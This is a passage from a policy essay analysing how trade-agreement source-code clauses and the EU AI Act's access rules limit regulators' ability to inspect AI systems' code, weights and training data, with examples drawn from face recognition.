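METR's researchers saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. A government can compel a company to disclose more, but many governments have signed trade agreements that limit when they may demand source code from foreign companies. The European Union's AI Act also sets an order of access, with source code last.

### What the trade clauses forbid

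One of the broadest clauses is Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA). Knowledge Ecology International, a Washington non-profit, reproduces it in full in its *KEI response to NTIA request for comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). The article's first paragraph bars each of the three countries from requiring access to source code, or its transfer, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by someone from either of the other two. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code.

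Under an exception in the second paragraph, a regulator or court may order the owner to preserve the code and hand it over for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as there are safeguards against leaks. The exception would cover an order like the one New Jersey's judges made for the breath tester. The clause protects only foreign owners, so an American regulator can demand from an American company whatever American law allows.

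Other agreements differ in what they protect and in who may still ask for code. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) and *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compare the agreements' texts. Kristina Irion, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, also co-wrote the second work, a policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

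| Agreement | What the clause protects | When a government may still demand access |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific agreement (CPTPP) | Source code of mass-market software, except software for critical infrastructure | For requirements related to patent applications or patent disputes; a government may also require changes to the code to make it lawful |
| USMCA | Source code, and algorithms expressed in it | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
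| EU–UK | Source code | When a court, tribunal or competition authority requires it, and in some other cases |
| UK–Ukraine | Source code and algorithms embedded in it, but not descriptions of them in prose | For investigations, inspections and similar checks, including those by designated certifying bodies |

The Pacific text is the oldest and has the narrowest exception for access. It bans demands for source code only as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use, so a court order in a single lawsuit may fall outside the ban even without an exception. Negotiators have added exceptions in later agreements as they noticed more situations where officials might need code.

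### The World Trade Organization and after

Japan first proposed the clause in the talks that led to the Pacific agreement, according to *Rules of the Road* (2023), a paper from CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon. The United States left that agreement but put a stronger version of the clause into the USMCA. In 2019 it proposed similar language in talks on electronic commerce among a group of World Trade Organization (WTO) members. Canada, the EU, Japan and others also supported a source code clause in those talks, while China and some developing countries opposed it.

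In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a clause in the WTO digital trade talks that would limit governments' power to demand source code. In *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code & Algorithms*, the campaigners Rangel and Wallach (2024) explain that it wanted to keep room for bills in Congress on AI and digital platforms. They found a source code clause in only 12 of the 181 agreements with terms on digital trade. In July 2024 the countries leading the WTO talks published a text without a source code clause.

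New Zealand has also stopped negotiating such clauses. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, had found that the Pacific agreement's clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in the design and training data of algorithms.

The retreat at the WTO left existing treaties in force, and some governments have since signed new ones. The EU has adopted a digital trade agreement with Singapore. Article 11 of that agreement covers algorithms as well as source code, according to *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The EU's earlier agreements with Japan, Mexico and Britain did not mention algorithms. EDRi complains that a regulator relying on an exception would still have to show that its demand was proportionate.

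India has accepted limits on source code access in its new trade agreement with the EU. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* criticizes the text for omitting the language on algorithmic accountability found in India's agreement with Britain, and for not requiring companies to preserve logs of system behavior. The missing log requirement matters less, because India can require logs under its own law.

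American policy has changed again under President Trump. The trade agreement that the United States signed with Malaysia in October 2025 bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. The USMCA came up for its first joint review in July 2026, but changing Article 19.16 would require the consent of all three countries.

### The case for the clauses

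Companies want the clauses mainly because of China. CCIA describes a Chinese certification programme that required equipment makers to disclose source code at a time when companies were alleging widespread theft of their technology, and it cites cases involving Motorola, Cisco and Tesla, among others. If an official passes the code to a local competitor, a company that has spent heavily on a product loses its advantage, and a court cannot undo the disclosure.

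This danger is real, but the clauses may not reduce it. Jones and colleagues point out that the governments accused of forcing disclosure have not signed treaties containing the clause, and that a company normally cannot invoke the clause itself and must rely on its government to complain. WTO rules already oblige members to protect trade secrets. The best reply is that once many countries share a clause, others must accept it to join them. China, which applied to join the Pacific agreement in 2021, would have to accept its source code clause.

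The other argument is that officials don't need the code. Google made this argument to the EU in 2021, in its statement about verifying an AI system's "performance". Casper and colleagues call that statement unsubstantiated. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) listed "unjustified access to source code" among the burdens it wanted removed from the Act.

CCIA refers to a broad consensus that laboratories can test and certify products without source code, and cites NIST's face recognition tests in a footnote. These tests show that a laboratory can measure error rates without the code. But they only weakly support the rest of the claim, because NIST doesn't certify products, cannot confirm which version customers receive, and would probably miss a secret rule in the code.

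Developers also give NIST working copies of their software, which is much more access than a customer has. A government that followed the example CCIA cites would require companies to deliver such copies, but BSA and others have recommended testing through an interface that the company controls.

Google's sentence is defensible if "performance" means accuracy, but not if it means everything a regulator may want to verify, including whether a program discards data without warning, as New York's DNA program did.

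CCIA accepts that officials may need to investigate code when they have evidence of illegal activity, and gives Volkswagen as its example. In that case, road tests raised the suspicion before anyone analysed the software, which is the order the industry prefers. The DNA case did not follow that order, because the laboratory had validated the program before adding the step that discarded data, and a defence expert found the step only by reading the code.

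### The case against

Jones and colleagues are most concerned about checks before a product goes on sale. If regulators can see code only in a specific investigation, they may not learn of a harmful practice until it has hurt people. Rangel and Wallach compare the clause to a treaty that would stop health agencies from requiring the formula and test data of a new medicine.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because drug regulators rely heavily on trials, which measure what a medicine does, and the source code clause doesn't stop a government from demanding trials of an AI product. Rangel and Wallach also write that, under the version proposed at the WTO, an agency would first have to prove a specific problem. The USMCA, on which that version was based, requires only a specific inspection or examination, which an official could open without proof that anything was wrong.

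The critics' argument about definitions is stronger. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result, which is broad enough to include a recipe. The ban covers only algorithms "expressed in that source code", but a company could argue that a document explaining those steps reveals the same algorithm. If a tribunal agreed, regulators could lose access to ordinary technical documentation as well as code. Britain and Ukraine prevented this in their agreement with a footnote that excludes prose descriptions.

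The treaties that Irion examined do not define "source code". Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition either, and think a tribunal might reasonably extend the term to trained models and even training data. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE expressly excludes weights and datasets from source code, which is a good argument against that broad reading. A company that relied on the narrow definition in Brussels would have trouble defending a broader one before a trade tribunal.

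In *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, a study for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, Irion (2021) concludes that a law requiring audits of inputs and outputs through a system's interfaces would also violate the clause, unless one of the general exceptions in trade law applied. She reasons that programmers write interfaces in source code too.

Irion's reading of the clause as covering interfaces is hard to accept. Someone who sends a photograph to an interface and receives a score has used the program without seeing its source code. If Irion were right, the clause would forbid the method that industry recommends in place of reading code. Governments could easily remove the doubt by stating in the treaty that the clause does not cover interfaces, as Jones and colleagues recommend.

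The UK–Ukraine agreement has some of the newest exceptions, which cover regulators, courts and designated certifying bodies. They don't mention trade unions or consumer groups, so a law that let shop workers' representatives examine a face recognition system's code before their employer installed it could break the agreement. So could a law that required disclosure in mediation.

Jones and colleagues would prefer to drop the source code clauses and rely on rules about trade secrets, which owners can enforce in national courts. Failing that, they want narrow definitions and a general exemption for AI regulation. The EU's agreement with New Zealand already has such an exemption for privacy and data protection.

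### Inspecting every face recognition product before sale

Canada belongs to both the USMCA and the Pacific agreement. If a Canadian regulator wanted to inspect every face recognition product before it is sold in Canada, whether these agreements allowed the inspection would depend on where the product comes from and what the regulator asks for.

Neither agreement's source code clause should stop the regulator from asking for a compiled copy of the software to test, because a compiled program is not source code. The regulator could run the same kind of tests as NIST and refuse to admit any product whose false match rate was too high for some group. These tests would answer most questions about bias.

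If the Canadian regulator asks for source code, the USMCA protects an American developer such as Paravision. The regulator could reply that it was carrying out a specific inspection of Paravision's product. But if it routinely demands the code of every product, its inspections are hardly "specific", and the critics are probably right that the exception would not cover them. For NEC, a Japanese company, protection depends on whether its product is "mass-market software". Software that unlocks a phone surely is, but a search system sold to a few dozen police forces may not be. Idemia is French, and Canada's agreement with the EU has no source code clause, so the regulator could demand Idemia's code. The three companies sell similar products, so there is no safety reason to treat them differently.

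The regulator's request for weights may or may not count as a request for source code, because the industry's definition of source code excludes weights but the broad reading that worries Jones and colleagues includes them.

The plan would also be impractical. A team that needed a month per product would take more than 37 years to read one product from each of the 451 developers in NIST's verification table, and many developers would have replaced their software long before then. Reading source code would also be the wrong way to measure error rates.

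Reading source code could reveal secret rules, and the regulator could deter them without reading every product's code. It could test all the products and read the code of a few chosen at random. If it chose a tenth of them each year, a product that stayed on sale for seven years would have about an even chance of having its code read. Each reading would look much more like a specific inspection than a demand for every company's code does, but a company could still object that it had to agree to the random selection before it could sell anything.

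Public buyers have more freedom, because trade agreements typically exempt government procurement from their digital chapters. A police force can therefore make access to code a condition of its contract. Jones and colleagues warn that the exemption may cover only the company that sells to the force, not the developer whose algorithm that company's product uses. The clauses restrict only governments, so a shop chain can also ask for the code, but few chains could make a large supplier agree.

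Under the EU–UK agreement, a regulator would have a better argument for routine checks. The agreement confirms that its general exceptions, which cover aims such as public safety, can apply to certification procedures. The regulator would still have to show that it needed the code for such an aim. If the aim was only to measure bias, NIST's results would be the obvious evidence that it didn't need the code.

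### The order of access in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category defined by use that includes recruitment, credit scoring and some kinds of face recognition. Once a high-risk system is on the market, a national market surveillance authority can check whether it complies. The authority gets access in this order:

1. It can see the provider's documentation and the datasets used to train and test the system.
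2. It can run tests or audits based on that material.
3. It can demand the source code, if it gives reasons and meets two conditions.

*Article 74*, paragraph 13, sets two conditions. The authority must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must have been "exhausted or proved insufficient". Because of the "or", the authority doesn't have to finish every conceivable test if it can explain why testing cannot answer its question, for example when the system may contain a rule that operates on three dates a year.

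This order is sensible for a complaint about unequal error rates, because an authority can measure those rates directly by testing the system but not by reading its code. It works less well for faults that nobody suspects. An authority that had read only the validation studies for New York's DNA program would have had no reason to call them insufficient, and so no grounds for requesting the code.

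Paragraph 13 also mentions only source code, although a face recognition network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. An authority may be able to get the weights under a 2019 regulation on product safety checks, which covers technical data and software embedded in products. But a provider could dispute whether the regulation covers the weights of a model running on its own servers.

A different rule applies before sale, when a certifying body (a "notified body" in the Act) examines a system. Under Annex VII, this body reads the documentation and has full access to the training and test data. It can ask the provider for more tests, and must carry out its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It may demand the trained model, including the relevant parameters (the weights), only when all other reasonable means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient".

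This provision uses "and", so on paper a certifying body must meet a stricter test to get the weights than a market surveillance authority must meet to get the code. But the weights it can obtain are more useful than code for auditing a neural network.

The EU AI Act's rules on access also fit the trade clauses. The clauses forbid governments to demand source code before a product is sold, and at that stage the Act gives certifiers access to the model instead. The Act allows access to the code after sale, when an authority is investigating a particular product.

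### What the trade department asked for

Irion obtained internal European Commission documents through a freedom of information request, and Luca Bertuzzi described them in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes* (Euractiv, 2023). They contained several requests about the draft AI Act from the Commission's trade department to its digital policy department. According to Bertuzzi, the documents showed that the Commission had restricted authorities' and outside auditors' access to source code because of a digital trade agreement.

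The documents are good evidence that trade officials influenced the draft, but this influence cannot account for all of the final text. The proposal that the Commission published in April 2021 let both market surveillance authorities and certifying bodies see source code if they gave reasons and needed it to assess compliance. The requirement that they exhaust other methods first, now the main limit on access, came later, as did the change from source code to trained models for certifying bodies. Industry lobbying may have influenced these changes as much as the trade agreement did.

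Jones and colleagues write that the EU had to reduce its regulatory ambitions to stay consistent with its trade commitments. Their only source for this is Bertuzzi's article, so their account isn't separate confirmation.

A trade clause on source code protects companies from the partner country, but the limits in the AI Act protect every developer, including European ones and those from countries with no such agreement. Negotiators who meant to protect European software abroad may therefore have helped restrict what European authorities can ask of companies at home.

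### Which biometric systems need outside assessment

Most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment software, assess their own products. Biometrics is the exception. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July 2026, lists three types of biometric system that certifying bodies can apply to assess:

- Remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a watchlist.
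- Biometric categorisation, which sorts people by characteristics such as race. The Act bans some forms of this outright.
- Emotion recognition.

Software that only confirms people are who they claim to be is not in this group. A bank can therefore compare a customer's selfie with a passport photograph using software that no certifying body has examined under these rules, even if the software accepts impostors far more often in one demographic group than in another.

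Even for the three listed types, outside assessment is not always compulsory. Under Article 43, a provider may assess itself if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards (technical standards written at the Commission's request) or the common specifications that the Commission can issue instead. If neither exists, or the provider applies them only in part, it must go to a certifying body. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, normally a data protection regulator, takes that role.

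These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Commission had wanted to link the start date to the completion of the standards. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, lawmakers dropped that idea, so the date holds whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late and the Commission has issued no common specifications, every provider of a new system of these three types will need an outside assessment, at least for a while.

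A product already on the market on 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A shop chain could therefore keep using a system it bought in 2027 for as long as the provider made no significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

DIGITALEUROPE and Bitkom had asked lawmakers to remove source code access during this revision, but the amendment left Article 74(13) and Annex VII unchanged. It also gave the power to demand code to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act against certain systems, including those built into very large online platforms.

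Another change in the amendment may do more for output testing. To measure error rates by ethnicity, a tester needs photographs labelled by ethnicity, and EU law tightly restricts such data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to other AI systems, if no other data would do and they delete the data afterwards. But they may not pass the data to anyone else, so a company could measure the bias in its own product but be unable to give an outside auditor the photographs needed to repeat the test.

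### General-purpose models

The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and has gone much further for them than Article 74 does. The Future of Life Institute (2026) noted that, for evaluating these models, the AI Act mentions only interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission had to decide what else those means included.

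BSA argued that the EU should not demand the weights of general-purpose AI models. It pointed out that regulators require developers to guard weights closely, and that an EU demand would encourage similar demands from countries with weaker legal protections. It preferred the approach in the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which lets a developer offer evaluators access through an interface, tests on its premises or secure hardware.

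The Commission did not adopt BSA's position. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to ask for source code, weights and any access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also inspect and alter the system's state while using the model. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but the Commission doesn't have to run every useful test through an interface before asking for more access.

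BSA's security concern is still reasonable, since stolen weights would be worth far more than most stolen source code. The Commission can reduce the risk by examining the model on the provider's computers instead of taking a copy. But the provider could then record the evaluators' questions and train the next version to answer them well, so the regulation also lets the Commission order a provider to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's access.
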